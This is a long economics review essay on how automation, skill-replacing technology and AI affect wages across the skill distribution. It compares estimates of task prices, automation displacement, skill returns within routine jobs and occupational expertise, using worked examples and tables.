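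Suppose men of one type are 20 percentage points more likely than men of another to do routine rather than abstract work, and their wages grew by 5 log points less. That would imply the price of abstract work rose 25 log points relative to the price of routine work.

Böhm's estimate for abstract work is also 25 log points, or about 28 per cent. The price of manual work rose by 33 log points relative to routine work, or about 39 per cent, and the price of routine work fell in absolute terms. The changes in task prices therefore form a clear U. The estimates hardly change when Böhm allows for a rising return to college or for the minimum wage. A larger supply of abstract and manual workers cannot explain the pattern, because it would have lowered the prices of those tasks.

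A U-shaped change in task prices need not produce U-shaped wage growth across the wage distribution, and Böhm's simulations generate almost any wage pattern depending on how workers' skills in the three tasks are correlated. One reason is that workers can overtake each other in the wage ranking. If a cleaner earns $10 and a clerk $12, and the price of cleaning rises by 39 per cent while clerical pay stays the same, the cleaner will earn $13.90. The lower of the two wages rises from $10 to $12, or 20 per cent, and the higher from $12 to $13.90, or 16 per cent. The percentiles therefore show nearly equal growth, although the cleaner's pay rose by 39 per cent and the clerk's did not change. The clerk also now earns less than the cleaner, a small wage valley that the percentiles cannot reveal.

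Böhm also allows for workers who care about more than pay. Under this assumption, abstract and manual jobs have substantially higher non-wage benefits than routine ones, which would help explain why people accept a pay cut to move from routine to manual work.

### How far to trust the price estimates

Böhm's results depend on the assumption that men with the same measured talents are equally skilled, on average, in both cohorts. If the later cohort was better at manual work than its test scores indicate, the method would count the extra skill as a higher price. In *Occupational Human Capital*, Suvorova estimates that manual workers' relative pay rose because later cohorts had more manual skill, not because the relative price of manual work rose. If that is right, the left-hand side of the U in task prices disappears. Böhm's sample is also limited to 27-year-old men, for whom accumulated experience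 would matter less than for almost any other group.

Like Sergio Firpo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux in 2013, Böhm treats skill in each task as a weighted sum of a worker's characteristics, only some of which the data record. The model lets the weights differ between tasks but also requires them to stay fixed over time, so only prices can change. A technology that made a good clerk's talent less useful in clerical work would violate this requirement.

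The main danger for panel methods such as Cortes's is confusing the price of skill with the skill workers gain through experience. Böhm and von Gaudecker (2021), in *The Performance of Recent Methods for Estimating Skill Prices in Panel Data*, tested several of these methods on simulated workers designed to resemble those in German records. They had set the prices themselves, so they could check whether each method recovered them. Methods that modelled skill growth properly gave generally robust estimates when there were only a few broad occupations and workers seldom switched between them. The estimates diverged more when workers switched often.

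Their preferred method estimates price changes from changes in wage growth. If the wages of clerks in their thirties grew 3 per cent a year in a base period and 1 per cent a year later, the method attributes the 2-point difference to a falling price for clerical work. This is correct if skill grows with age at the same speed in both periods and prices were constant in the base period. If prices were already falling then, the estimate captures only how much faster they fell afterwards.

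The simulations show that the methods work when simulated workers choose jobs broadly as the model assumes. They provide much less reassurance about how real workers behave, and the dispute with Suvorova is about how skilled real cohorts were. The fall in the price of routine work relative to abstract work looks solid, because several methods agree on it. Most of the same methods also support a rise in the price of manual work relative to routine work, but that finding is less secure.

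### Automation and the pay of 500 groups

None of these price estimates measures automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, published in final form in 2022, tie wages to it more directly. They estimate what share of its tasks each of their 500 demographic groups lost to machines. For every industry they multiply three numbers, and then add up the results:

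task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's pay earned in the industry × the group's concentration in routine jobs there × the percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's income due to automation)

A group's concentration in routine jobs is measured relative to the industry's whole workforce. For example, a group might earn 40 per cent of its pay in an industry where automation has cut labour's share by 20 per cent, and be 1.25 times as concentrated in routine jobs as that workforce. If the group faces no automation in other industries, its displacement is 0.4 × 1.25 × 20 per cent, or 10 per cent.

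Acemoglu and Restrepo use each industry's adoption of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery to isolate the part of the fall in labour's share due to automation. Together these account for 45 per cent of the variation in the change in labour's share across 49 industries. The resulting displacement ranges from zero to about 25 per cent across groups of workers. Between 1980 and 2016, real wages fell by 12 per cent for the fifth of groups with the most displacement and rose by about 26 per cent for the least exposed groups.

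The headline range of 50 to 70 per cent refers to differences in wage growth between these 500 group averages. Displacement on its own, measured from the whole fall in labour's share, explains 67 per cent of that variation. With controls for education, sex and the performance of the industries where each group works, it explains 55 per cent, or 53 per cent on the measure built from automation alone. The range does not cover inequality between people of the same age, sex, race and schooling, which is a large part of the total. This kind of regression also does not show whether automation raised or lowered average pay, because any gain common to everyone drops out of the comparison.

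Acemoglu and Restrepo model an economy in which displaced workers compete for other people's tasks and industries grow or shrink in response. They estimate that automation accounts for about half of the changes in wages between groups of workers and 80 per cent of the rise in the college premium. It lowers the real wages of people who did not finish high school by 8.8 per cent for men and 2.3 per cent for women, and raises overall productivity by only 3.4 per cent over 36 years.

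These estimates call for caution because the measure assumes that only routine tasks can be automated. It therefore gives low displacement to any group that does little routine work, including many low-paid ones. Part of the pattern across the wage range comes from how the study classifies occupations, though Acemoglu and Restrepo report very similar results with other measures of which tasks machines can do. Labour's share of an industry's income can also fall because firms gain market power or face import competition, but the estimates change little when Acemoglu and Restrepo control for both and for the decline of unions.

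The effect of education is harder to separate from that of displacement, because displacement was much greater among workers without a degree. When the regression leaves out displacement, education alone explains 55 per cent of the variation, and graduates' pay grows 25 per cent more than that of high-school graduates. Including displacement eliminates that gap, and skill-biased technical change, as the study measures it, then accounts for only about 10 per cent. Displacement is also associated with slower wage growth within education groups, which makes the result more convincing.

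Composition effects can distort group averages too. Americans without a high-school diploma were a much smaller and perhaps less able group in 2016 than in 1980, which would have lowered their average pay even without automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo's check on earlier decades partly answers this concern. Schooling was also spreading fast between 1950 and 1980, yet wages did not grow significantly more slowly in those years for the groups that automation later displaced.

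Displacement was highest for groups in the middle of the 1980 wage range, which should favour a U-shaped pattern of wage growth. But real wages fell most for the least educated, and the dip that Acemoglu and Loebbing drew from these estimates was very shallow. The study is strong evidence that wage gaps widened in the upper part of the range, but only weak evidence that wages in the middle fell relative to both ends.

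### Pay by education and by cognitive skill

If skill is measured by education, workers with some college but no four-year degree are the most likely squeezed middle. *Routine-biased technological change and wages by education level* (Bosquet, Maarek and Moiteaux, 2021) shows that their job prospects worsened considerably. Between 1970 and 2017, abstract occupations grew from 26 to 43 per cent of American jobs, but the share of this group working in them fell from 36 to 35 per cent. The share in manual occupations rose from 19 to 33 per cent.

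To estimate the effect on pay, Bosquet and colleagues compared local labour markets from 1970 to 2010. They predicted each area's loss of routine jobs from its initial mix of industries and how fast each industry was losing routine work nationally, so that local wage changes could not drive the result. Areas where the share of routine work was 5.7 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher at the start had lower wage growth over the next ten years.

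| Education | Effect on average wages |
|---|---|
| No college | −3.3% |
| Some college, under four years | −2.5% |
| Four-year degree or more | Little or none |

The least educated lost at least as much as the middle group, so the pattern is steeper at the top but shows no sign of a U shape. However, the "no college" group combines high-school graduates with people who never finished high school, so a dip between those two groups would not show.

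More than 80 per cent of the loss for workers with some college, and more than 90 per cent for those without, occurred within occupations and industries, and little came from moves to worse-paid work. For workers without a four-year degree, routine jobs had paid hardly more than manual ones, so moving to manual work reduced their pay less than the usual account implies. Most of the loss apparently came from extra competition for the remaining jobs, and young workers lost the most.

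Manual service workers also lost pay, which is hard to reconcile with the view that computers caused the rise in the price of manual work that Böhm finds. Both findings can hold if the loss of routine jobs pushed service pay down while something else pushed it up. A fall in average pay within an occupation can reflect lower skill as well as a lower price, since former clerks who are new to care work may be less good at it.

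A model that ranks people by skills rather than schooling gives a more favourable answer for the U. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Semi-Nonparametric Models of Multidimensional Matching*, match American workers, described by their cognitive and manual skills, to jobs, described by how much of each they demand. With manual skill held constant, and leaving out interactions between the two skills, an extra unit of cognitive skill adds to a worker's pay

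*a* × (cognitive demand of the worker's job) + *b*

where *a* measures how much more a skilled worker contributes in a demanding job, and *b* is the value of skill in any job. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the extra unit is worth 4 in a job with a demand of 1, and 13 in a job with a demand of 4. More skilled workers get the more demanding jobs, so pay is flatter at low skill and steeper at high skill. That shape comes from the model's assumptions, whatever the data look like. A valley in the level of pay would require *b* to be negative, with extra cognitive skill actually reducing output in the simplest jobs.

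The change over time is more informative. An earlier version of the model, by the economist Ilse Lindenlaub, assumed that skills and job demands follow bell curves. This assumption forces the wage schedule to be quadratic, and the model could not reproduce the faster wage growth at both ends of the American distribution between 1990 and 2010. Kim and Lee drop the assumption and fit that pattern much better. They also find a larger shift in favour of cognitive skill than Lindenlaub did. But their comparison begins in 1990, and the U-shaped pattern of American wage growth depends heavily on the starting year.

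## Technology that makes skill less useful within routine jobs

Many estimates of changes in routine pay assume that when the price of routine work falls, every routine worker's pay falls by the same percentage. In *Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality*, Danieli (2026) drops that assumption because three facts are hard to explain with the usual account.

- Routine workers filled the whole lower half of the wage distribution almost evenly. A fall in the price of their work should have lowered pay throughout that half, not mainly near the median.
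- Middle wages stopped falling behind low wages around 2000, but routine employment kept shrinking.
- Routine employment fell a lot, while average pay in routine jobs fell only a little.

Danieli's explanation is skill-replacing technology, which leaves workers in their jobs but makes their skill matter less. Cashiers once needed arithmetic, and those who were good at it were worth more to a shop. Now the till does the sums, so a cashier who is poor at arithmetic can do the job about as well as one who is good at it. Computers also store procedures and customer details that office administrators used to memorise, and machines do much of the lifting that once made strong production workers more valuable.

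### When technology lowers the return to skill

In the model, each worker has a single level of skill and chooses between manual, routine and abstract work. A worker's wage is their output multiplied by its price. At first, an extra unit of skill raises output least in manual work and most in abstract work, so the least skilled do manual jobs, the most skilled do abstract jobs and the rest do routine ones.

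Better technology makes all routine workers more productive, but it can affect the return to skill in three ways. It is skill-neutral if everyone's output rises by the same percentage, skill-enhancing if better workers' output rises by a larger percentage, and skill-replacing if it rises by a smaller one. The effect depends on which part of the job the machine takes over. If the machine does the part that needs the most skill, workers spend their time on simpler tasks, where they differ less. If it does the easy part, they spend more time on the hard part and skill matters more. Danieli accepts that there are examples of both, so only data can show which type was more common.

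Pay in routine jobs can fall even when routine workers produce more. In the model, routine, manual and abstract output are poor substitutes for one another, so a larger supply of routine output lowers its price. All routine workers face the same fall in price, but the least skilled may gain enough productivity to outweigh it. The most skilled gain less productivity and lose the most pay. Because the best-paid routine workers used to earn close to the median wage, their losses lowered wages in the middle of the distribution.

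This invented example shows how the effect moves down the wage distribution. Seven workers have 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 points of skill, and each takes whichever job pays them most. An hour of manual work pays 10 plus 0.50 per point, and an hour of abstract work pays 1 plus 2 per point. For simplicity, only the pay schedule for routine work changes. The table leaves out the top three workers, who always do abstract work.

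| | Before | Early | Later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine pay schedule | 9 + 1.00 per point | 9.65 + 0.80 per point | 10.60 + 0.20 per point | 10.55 + 0.10 per point |
| 1 point | 10.50 (manual) | 10.50 (manual) | 10.80 (routine) | 10.65 (routine) |
| 3 points | 12.00 (routine) | 12.05 (routine) | 11.50 (manual) | 11.50 (manual) |
| 5 points | 14.00 (routine) | 13.65 (routine) | 12.50 (manual) | 12.50 (manual) |
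| 7 points (median) | 16.00 (routine) | 15.25 (routine) | 15.00 (abstract) | 15.00 (abstract) |
| Median ÷ lowest wage | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.39 | 1.41 |

Early on, the median worker's wage falls by almost 5 per cent, while the least skilled routine worker's wage rises slightly. Average routine pay falls by only 2.5 per cent. The median wage moves closer to the lowest wage and further from the highest, so wages polarise.

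Later, skill raises pay less in routine work than in manual work. The more skilled routine workers leave for manual or abstract jobs, and the least skilled worker in the economy takes a routine one. Any further fall in routine pay then lowers the lowest wage instead of the median wage, and the gap between them begins to widen.

The widening is slight because the lowest-paid worker can always return to manual work at 10.50. Danieli's general result for this stage is also ambiguous, because the gap between routine and manual workers grows while gaps among the remaining routine workers continue to shrink. The model is therefore better at explaining why inequality in the lower half stopped falling than at explaining a large rise.

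### Following the same workers from 1980 to 2017

The model predicts that the return to skill in routine jobs should have fallen and that the people in those jobs should have become less skilled. Danieli tests both predictions with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the survey of American families that Cortes used. The estimated equation is roughly

log wage = pay level of the occupation that year + (return to skill in that occupation and year × worker's skill) + effect of experience + error

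The method estimates each worker's skill from their pay over the years and treats that skill as fixed. Unlike a standard panel regression, it lets the return to skill vary by occupation and year. If two clerks stay in clerical work and the gap between their log wages shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the return to skill in clerical work has halved.

A few years of pay measure someone's skill only roughly, and this error would bias the estimates. Danieli therefore compares the average pay and average estimated skill of workers with different amounts of schooling, so that individual errors largely cancel out. The return to skill is then the extra pay associated with an additional year of schooling, divided by the extra skill associated with that year.

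The estimated return to skill in routine occupations halved between 1987 and 2017. It fell much less in abstract occupations and hardly changed in manual ones. The return was higher in routine occupations than in manual ones in the late 1980s, but it became lower during the 1990s. Estimates using a finer classification of jobs show that between 1985 and 1997 the return fell in administrative, production, machine-operating and sales work, and rose among managers, professionals, technicians and service workers.

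Routine workers also became less skilled. In the early 1980s their average skill was close to that of the whole workforce, and by 2015 it had dropped below that of manual workers. The date of this crossover is uncertain. Danieli (2022), in *Revisiting U.S. Wage Inequality at the Bottom 50%*, used data up to 2011 and found that it had happened by 2009. The drop in skill lowered routine workers' pay only modestly, because skill no longer raised pay much in these jobs. Routine workers in 2017 would have earned about 6 per cent more if they had been as skilled as those of 1980.

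Most of the change came from people entering work. In the early 1980s, almost half of those in the middle third of the skill range took routine jobs. After 2010, only about a third did. As a result, routine work moved down the wage distribution. During the 1990s, jobs became less routine mainly above the 40th percentile of wages, and during the 2000s mainly between the 20th and the 40th.

Danieli's finding that the average skill of workers in routine jobs fell also helps to distinguish skill-replacing technology from Autor and Dorn's explanation, in which growing demand for services raised pay at the bottom of the wage distribution. Higher demand for cleaners and carers should have drawn the least skilled workers out of routine jobs and so raised the average skill of those who remained.

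### Easier jobs and less-skilled recruits

*Partial automation and the technology-enabled deskilling of routine jobs* (Downey, 2021), the published version of the study mentioned earlier, argues that technology often makes a job easier and leaves it to a lower-paid worker. The 2015 draft gives the examples of clerks who keep track of materials and production, statistical clerks, and photographic process workers. Software and digital equipment took over much of the difficult work in all three occupations. The occupations' shares of employment still held steady or rose during the 1980s and 1990s, while the proportion of their workers in the bottom fifth of the wage distribution nearly tripled.

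Downey studied 26 industries where at least 60 per cent of workers had middle-wage occupations in 1990. These industries' share of national employment grew by 15 per cent between 1990 and 2006. From 1993 their average pay fell by about 6 per cent relative to other industries, and changes in workers' education, age and other recorded characteristics account for about two-thirds of that fall. Much of the apparent drop in middle-wage pay therefore came from changes in who worked in these industries. Technology may have caused those changes by making it possible to hire different people.

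Downey estimates in a draft paper that lowering the minimum wage by one dollar, by making machine operators cheaper, raises technology use in the average industry by 30 per cent and reduces routine workers' share of the wage bill by 1 percentage point. A study that looks only at how the minimum wage raises low pay would miss this effect on middle-wage workers.

In *Automation, Deskilling, and Labor Supply*, Ong and Png (2021) studied a supermarket that automated payment and left its cashiers to scan the goods. Cashiers valued the simpler job as much as a 4.1 per cent pay rise and were willing to do 11 per cent more work. The study also found that without map apps, drivers who knew the roads poorly were three times less likely to work for ride-hailing services than those who knew them well. These results support the idea that simpler jobs attract more labour, but they don't show whether pay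 gaps between good and bad cashiers narrowed.

### Wage polarisation without a change in average pay

To estimate how much of wage polarisation could be explained by skill-replacing technology, Danieli needed a method that captures changes in pay gaps within occupations. Earlier decompositions had attributed little of the polarisation to occupations, but they mainly measured changes in each occupation's average pay.

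Danieli measures polarisation by the skewness of log wages, the average cubed distance from the mean, with distance in standard deviations. Skewness is zero when the distribution is symmetric, and it rises when wages at both ends grow relative to the middle. It splits exactly into three parts:

skewness = within-occupation part + between-occupation part + 3 × covariance of occupations' average pay and pay variance

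The within-occupation part is the asymmetry of pay inside each occupation, averaged across occupations. The between-occupation part is the asymmetry of average pay across occupations. The covariance part is larger when better-paid occupations also have wider pay gaps among their workers.

Suppose two clerks have log wages of −2 and 0, measured from the overall average, and two managers have 0 and +2. New technology makes the clerks equally productive, so both now have log wages of −1. Each occupation's average stays the same, but the four wages change from −2, 0, 0 and 2 to −1, −1, 0 and 2. The lowest wage rises, the second-lowest falls, and the top two don't change. Skewness rises from zero to about 0.8, entirely through the covariance part.

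The actual figures come from the Current Population Survey for 1992 to 2002, when most of the rise in skewness took place.

| Part of skewness | 1992 | 2002 | Change | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within occupations | 0.033 | 0.040 | +0.006 | 6.6% |
| Between occupations | −0.042 | −0.028 | +0.014 | 14.9% |
| Link between average pay and pay variance | 0.103 | 0.178 | +0.075 | 78.5% |
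| Total | 0.095 | 0.190 | +0.095 | 100% |

More than three-quarters of the rise came from the growing covariance between an occupation's average pay and its pay variance. If the main cause had been an equal percentage loss for all routine workers, most of the rise should have been between occupations. Danieli also held each occupation's size and average pay at their 1992 values and let only the variance change, which reproduced the whole increase in the covariance part. Grouping workers by industry or education instead of occupation left much more of the rise unexplained.

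Even so, Danieli's claim that skill-replacing technology can explain 93 per cent of the trend is generous. The figure combines the covariance and between-occupation parts, but the usual account already predicts changes in occupations' average pay. The covariance part comes about equally from shrinking pay gaps in low-paid occupations and growing gaps in high-paid ones. The model predicts larger gaps in abstract work because less-skilled people move into it, but many other explanations of rising inequality among professionals and managers predict them too. The shrinking gaps in low-paid jobs are the more distinctive prediction, and they account for roughly two-fifths of the total rise in skewness.

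### How much the evidence depends on its assumptions

Cashiers contributed more than any other occupation to the increase in the covariance part, though they made up only 1.9 per cent of the workforce. This fits the arithmetic example, but cashiers usually count as sales workers, and Danieli classifies sales as manual rather than routine work when using three broad groups. Danieli reports that moving sales into the routine group makes little difference to the results.

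Many cashiers also earn close to the minimum wage, which Congress raised during the period. A higher minimum wage narrows pay gaps in the lowest-paid jobs, which would also increase the covariance part. Danieli replies that it should have narrowed gaps in low-paid service jobs too, but the narrowing was much stronger in routine jobs. This answer is reasonable for routine workers as a whole but weaker for cashiers. The analysis also drops the top and bottom 5 per cent of wages, because errors in reported hours distort them most, and this excludes some of the workers whom the minimum wage affects most.

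The decomposition does not directly support the later part of the model's account. It focuses on 1992 to 2002 because new occupation codes make comparisons with other years less reliable. In a longer series that tries to correct for the codes, skewness and its three parts were all stable after 2002. The reversal that the model is meant to explain was also small, since the 50/10 ratio barely rose between 2000 and 2012 and then fell again. The return to skill in routine work stayed low throughout, so something else must explain the recent gains at the bottom of the wage distribution.

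The panel estimates have a different weakness, because schooling may be related to only some of the skills that employers reward. If analytical skill lost value in routine jobs while dexterity or patience did not, the estimates would mostly reflect that loss. Danieli calculates that even a large bias from schooling would probably not change the trend much. The results are also similar when the method allows a worker's skill to differ between types of job.

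Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that pay gaps among routine workers might also shrink because automation eliminates jobs that paid people more than they could earn elsewhere. The gaps would then narrow even if skill mattered as much as before. But people who were well paid only because of their job should not be high earners after moving to another type of work. Danieli finds that workers who ranked high in one type of job usually ranked high in the next, which favours the skill explanation, at least for people who moved.

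None of Danieli's tests measures technology adoption, so Danieli relies for causal evidence on a 2017 paper by Paul Gaggl and Greg Wright, who used a British tax incentive to compare firms with different exposure to new technology. They found that the technology narrowed pay gaps among routine workers in the same firm. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but not that it was large enough to reshape the American wage distribution.

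Evidence from other countries is of limited help. Danieli finds similar patterns in Israel and suggests that stronger labour-market institutions may have hidden them elsewhere. This is possible, but one could use the same argument to defend almost any theory of technology and wages against contrary evidence from abroad.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Danieli's main model treats routine work as a single occupation. Autor and Thompson (2025) ask in *Expertise* why computers affected routine occupations so differently from one another. Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks were similarly open to automation. Hourly pay in the table is adjusted for inflation.

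| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent while their employment fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent while their employment grew by 175 per cent. Inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned almost 50 per cent more.

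Autor and Thompson explain why pay rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks by looking at the tasks that computers left to each. Computers took over basic book-keeping from accounting clerks, who still had to solve problems that require training. Fewer people could do the remaining job, and it paid more. Computers also took over some of the inventory clerks' tasks, such as calculating prices and checking whether goods met specifications. These clerks still counted, weighed and shelved stock, which most adults can do with little training, so more people could enter the occupation and pay fell.

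This argument depends on employers bundling tasks into jobs. Workers in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks, so the hardest one keeps out less expert workers. Removing that task lets them in, whereas removing an easy one gives existing workers more time for what they do best. In the task models described earlier, employers can assign each task separately to whichever worker does it most cheaply, so removing one does not change who is qualified for the rest.

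Autor and Thompson tested the idea with a measure of expertise that did not use pay. They scored the words in official task descriptions, counting a word as expert if it is rare and usually appears in one field. "Elasticity" scores high because it appears mostly in economics, while "pernicious" is also rare but scores lower because it appears in many fields. They then compared the official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018, using a language model to match tasks despite changes in wording.

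They found that an increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with about 18 per cent higher pay relative to other occupations, and an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation with about 5 per cent lower employment. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations with 10 per cent more tasks had about 3 per cent higher pay and 14 per cent more jobs. A count of the tasks that machines have removed is therefore a poor guide to pay unless it also records how much expertise those tasks needed.

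Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost every routine task it had in 1977. Relative pay later fell in the occupations where this would have lowered expertise and rose in those where it would have raised it, and the relationship was about equally strong in both directions. Danieli explains the small fall in average routine pay by gains for less-skilled routine workers, which partly offset losses for more skilled ones in the same kind of work. Autor and Thompson's results offer another reason, which is that some routine occupations lost while others gained.

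The wage results are fairly robust, but changes in expertise explain only about 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth that remains after accounting for broad occupation groups. Word scores are also a rough measure of expertise. Among managers, higher-scoring occupations tended to pay less, apparently because official descriptions of executive work are vague.

The evidence that losing routine tasks changed employment by changing the expertise a job requires is less robust. The result appears only when Autor and Thompson exclude four occupations with steep job losses: telephone operators, office-machine operators, textile-machine operators and lathe operators. They argue that these occupations do not fit their model, which assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines cannot do. But these occupations are among the clearest examples of work that machines replaced, so excluding them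 limits the result to occupations that survived.

Composition effects are a problem here too, because Autor and Thompson could not establish how much of the change in pay came from employers paying the same workers differently and how much from hiring different workers. They also acknowledge that accounting clerks may have lost jobs because employers' demand for accounting was limited, not because fewer people were qualified.

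The two theories imply different changes in the wage distribution. Autor and Thompson assume that everyone qualified for an occupation produces the same amount in it, so automation changes the pay of whole occupations. These changes would appear mainly in the between-occupation part of Danieli's decomposition, which accounts for only 15 per cent of the rise in skewness. Their theory is therefore more useful for predicting which routine occupations will gain or lose than for explaining the U-shaped wage growth of the 1990s.

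Automation can also raise the value of skill across a whole firm. Using job advertisements, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) found that firms that adopted information technology asked for a wider range of skills and offered higher pay to workers at different skill levels. They argue that when machines take over some tasks, employers pay more for skill in the tasks that remain. This argument fits accounting clerks but not inventory clerks, and Danieli finds the opposite for routine work on average. Danieli also suggests that AI may make skill matter less in non-routine jobs. That would depend on whether AI takes over the harder or easier tasks in those jobs.

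## What models predict AI will do to pay at each skill level

Economic models make nearly opposite predictions about how AI will affect pay. Some predict that low-paid workers will do worst and high-paid workers best, others predict the reverse, and one predicts losses for people who know about as much as the AI does. The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions about which tasks AI takes over, which tasks it makes easier, and whether it can work without a person. Most of the models assume competitive labour markets, so that assumption doesn't explain the disagreement.

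### Automation that spreads in both directions

Acemoglu and Loebbing model AI as a change in which tasks machines are good at. In their calibrated model, machine productivity is highest for fairly simple tasks and lower for tasks that are simpler or more complex. Their AI scenario flattens this curve without raising the peak. They reason that generative AI may barely improve machines at work that software and robots already do, such as clerical processing and welding, but will make them useful for tasks that people still do. They choose the amount of flattening so that total output, net of machine costs, rises by as much as it would after another 79 per cent fall in the cost of capital.

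Wages polarise again, but unevenly. Compared with cheaper capital, AI causes larger losses at the bottom and larger gains at the top. It improves machines less at the tasks they already do and takes over more new tasks, many of them simple. The most skilled workers keep their tasks and benefit from the extra output.

In an interview about the paper by Acemoglu and Loebbing, Loebbing said AI's effect could become "more linear", with the risk of displacement rising as pay falls. That goes further than the published scenario, in which a U-shape remains. Loebbing also called this part of the paper more speculative than the other simulations.

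The model's calibration largely determines which workers it predicts will be safe from AI. With the published parameters, machines' productivity relative to the median worker is about 1,700 times lower in the simplest task than in the machines' best task, and about 10 million billion times lower in a task halfway up the complexity scale. Halving the curvature of this productivity profile around the same peak would reduce the simplest task's gap to a factor of about 40, but the halfway task's gap would still be a factor of about 100 million. Almost any flattening would therefore expose simple work long before complex work. However, the parameters were fitted to past wage changes, not to evidence about AI.

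The single scale of complexity also implies that AI will be able to do cleaning and kitchen work before law or medicine, although a language model cannot clean a room. The predicted pay losses at the bottom of the scale are therefore more plausible for simple office work than for manual work, unless robots also improve.

### When AI competes with people who know as much as it does

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) avoids that problem by modelling only cognitive work. A person with knowledge of 0.6 can solve 60 per cent of the problems that come up. Anyone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable colleague, but each request takes some of that colleague's time. Firms therefore employ less knowledgeable people as workers, who attempt every problem, and more knowledgeable people as solvers, who take the ones the workers cannot solve.

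In this model, AI has one fixed level of knowledge, and firms can run so many copies of it that human time is the scarce resource. AI can be a worker or a solver if it is autonomous, but can only give advice if it is not.

If AI is autonomous, some copies work alone, so the rent for a copy equals what it can produce by itself. A person with the same knowledge cannot charge more than that. Before AI, that person earned more, because people produce more in teams than alone. Workers at AI's level therefore always lose, and Ide and Talamàs prove that any winners must be at the extremes of the knowledge range.

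The table applies their equations to two levels of AI. It assumes that knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so each person's knowledge matches their percentile, and that answering a request takes half as long as attempting a problem.

| Knowledge percentile | Wage before AI | Wage with AI at the 42.5th percentile | Wage with AI at the 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 (−25%) | 0.43 (+19%) |
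| 20 | 0.45 | 0.33 (−26%) | 0.51 (+14%) |
| 42.5 | 0.58 | 0.43 (−26%) | 0.61 (+6%) |
| 60 | 0.69 | 0.68 (−2%) | 0.70 (+1%) |
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.48 (+47%) | 0.85 (−15%) |
| 100 | 1.58 | 2.00 (+27%) | 2.00 (+27%) |

The weaker AI lowers pay for everyone in the lower half. It competes with them for ordinary work, and the best solvers switch to supervising AI, so the people left to help human workers know less. The stronger AI gives the least knowledgeable people cheap help with hard problems. In this example, they start to gain once AI can solve about 71 per cent of problems.

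With the stronger AI, wage growth is U-shaped. Roughly the bottom 63 per cent and the top 5 per cent gain, while the people between them lose. Ide and Talamàs derive these gains at both ends from a theory of how firms organise work, but pay still rises with knowledge at every level. The people who lose are in the upper part of the knowledge range, unlike the clerks and machine operators of the routine-work account, and this group moves further up as AI improves.

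Non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable workers most. It does not compete with them for ordinary work, and it is cheaper to use because it cannot produce anything on its own. The most knowledgeable workers gain less than they do from autonomous AI, because they have no AI workers to supervise and face competition from AI as advisers. Total output is also lower than with autonomous AI. Ide and Talamàs expect real economies to fall between the two cases, since AI can already do some jobs alone but only assists in others.

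These results also assume there is always more worthwhile work than people and machines can do. When Ide and Talamàs drop that assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

### AI that makes tasks easier

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, add an effect that the models above leave out, which they call simplification. AI can lower the skill that a task requires, as well as automate some tasks and speed up others. Simplification resembles Danieli's skill-replacing technology, but applies to professional work as well as routine work.

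In their model, workers have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), and each task requires some level of each. They use the careers of Americans surveyed since 1979 to estimate how much less productive workers are when their skills fall below the required level. The loss increases faster than the shortfall, so simplifying a task helps the least qualified workers most. The table applies their estimate to one skill, measured on an official seven-level scale.

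| Worker's skill | Productivity loss before AI | Rise in output if AI lowers the requirement by one level |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the requirement | None | None |
| One level short | 4% | 4.5% |
| Two levels short | 16% | 14% |
| Three levels short | 33% | 25% |

Althoff and Reichardt asked several language models to judge what AI could do for each of about 19,500 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers about a quarter of their time on average and can automate 22 per cent of tasks. When AI lowers a skill requirement, it most often does so by one level.

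In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 per cent and the 90/10 ratio, the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, falls by 24 per cent. The gains are largest at the bottom and almost zero at the 99th percentile. The ratio falls by 13 per cent with slow progress and by 33 per cent with rapid progress. Verbal skill loses more value than manual or mathematical skill.

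Nearly all of the narrowing in inequality comes from simplification. Without it, inequality would rise slightly. But simplification also lowers average wages by about 3 per cent, because people learn less on the job when their tasks are easier. Saving time raises average wages by about 22 per cent, and automation raises them by about 8 per cent.

Automation changes inequality much less in this model than in Acemoglu and Loebbing's. When AI takes over part of an occupation, everyone in it loses the same tasks and spends more time on the rest. Automation therefore changes relative pay within the occupation only if the lost tasks were unusually hard or easy. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, displaced workers have to take tasks from other workers, so the harm spreads to them too.

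The large rise in average wages also depends on AI being cheap to adopt. Althoff and Reichardt used data on who used AI at work in 2024 to estimate adoption costs, including training and reorganisation. These costs range from 28 per cent of a worker's output for the slowest learners to 22 per cent for the fastest. With them included, the 90/10 ratio still falls by 15 per cent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 per cent, so some workers' pay must fall. Althoff and Reichardt regard this version as conservative because the costs may shrink as firms gain experience.

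Job advertisements provide some support for the language models' ratings, since after 2022 they began to require less expertise in occupations rated easier to simplify. But the conclusion about inequality also requires firms to keep employing people for the simplified tasks. If AI can bring a novice close to an expert's standard, it may soon be able to do the task alone. This matters because Ide and Talamàs find that the least knowledgeable gain most from an AI that only advises but can lose from one that works independently.

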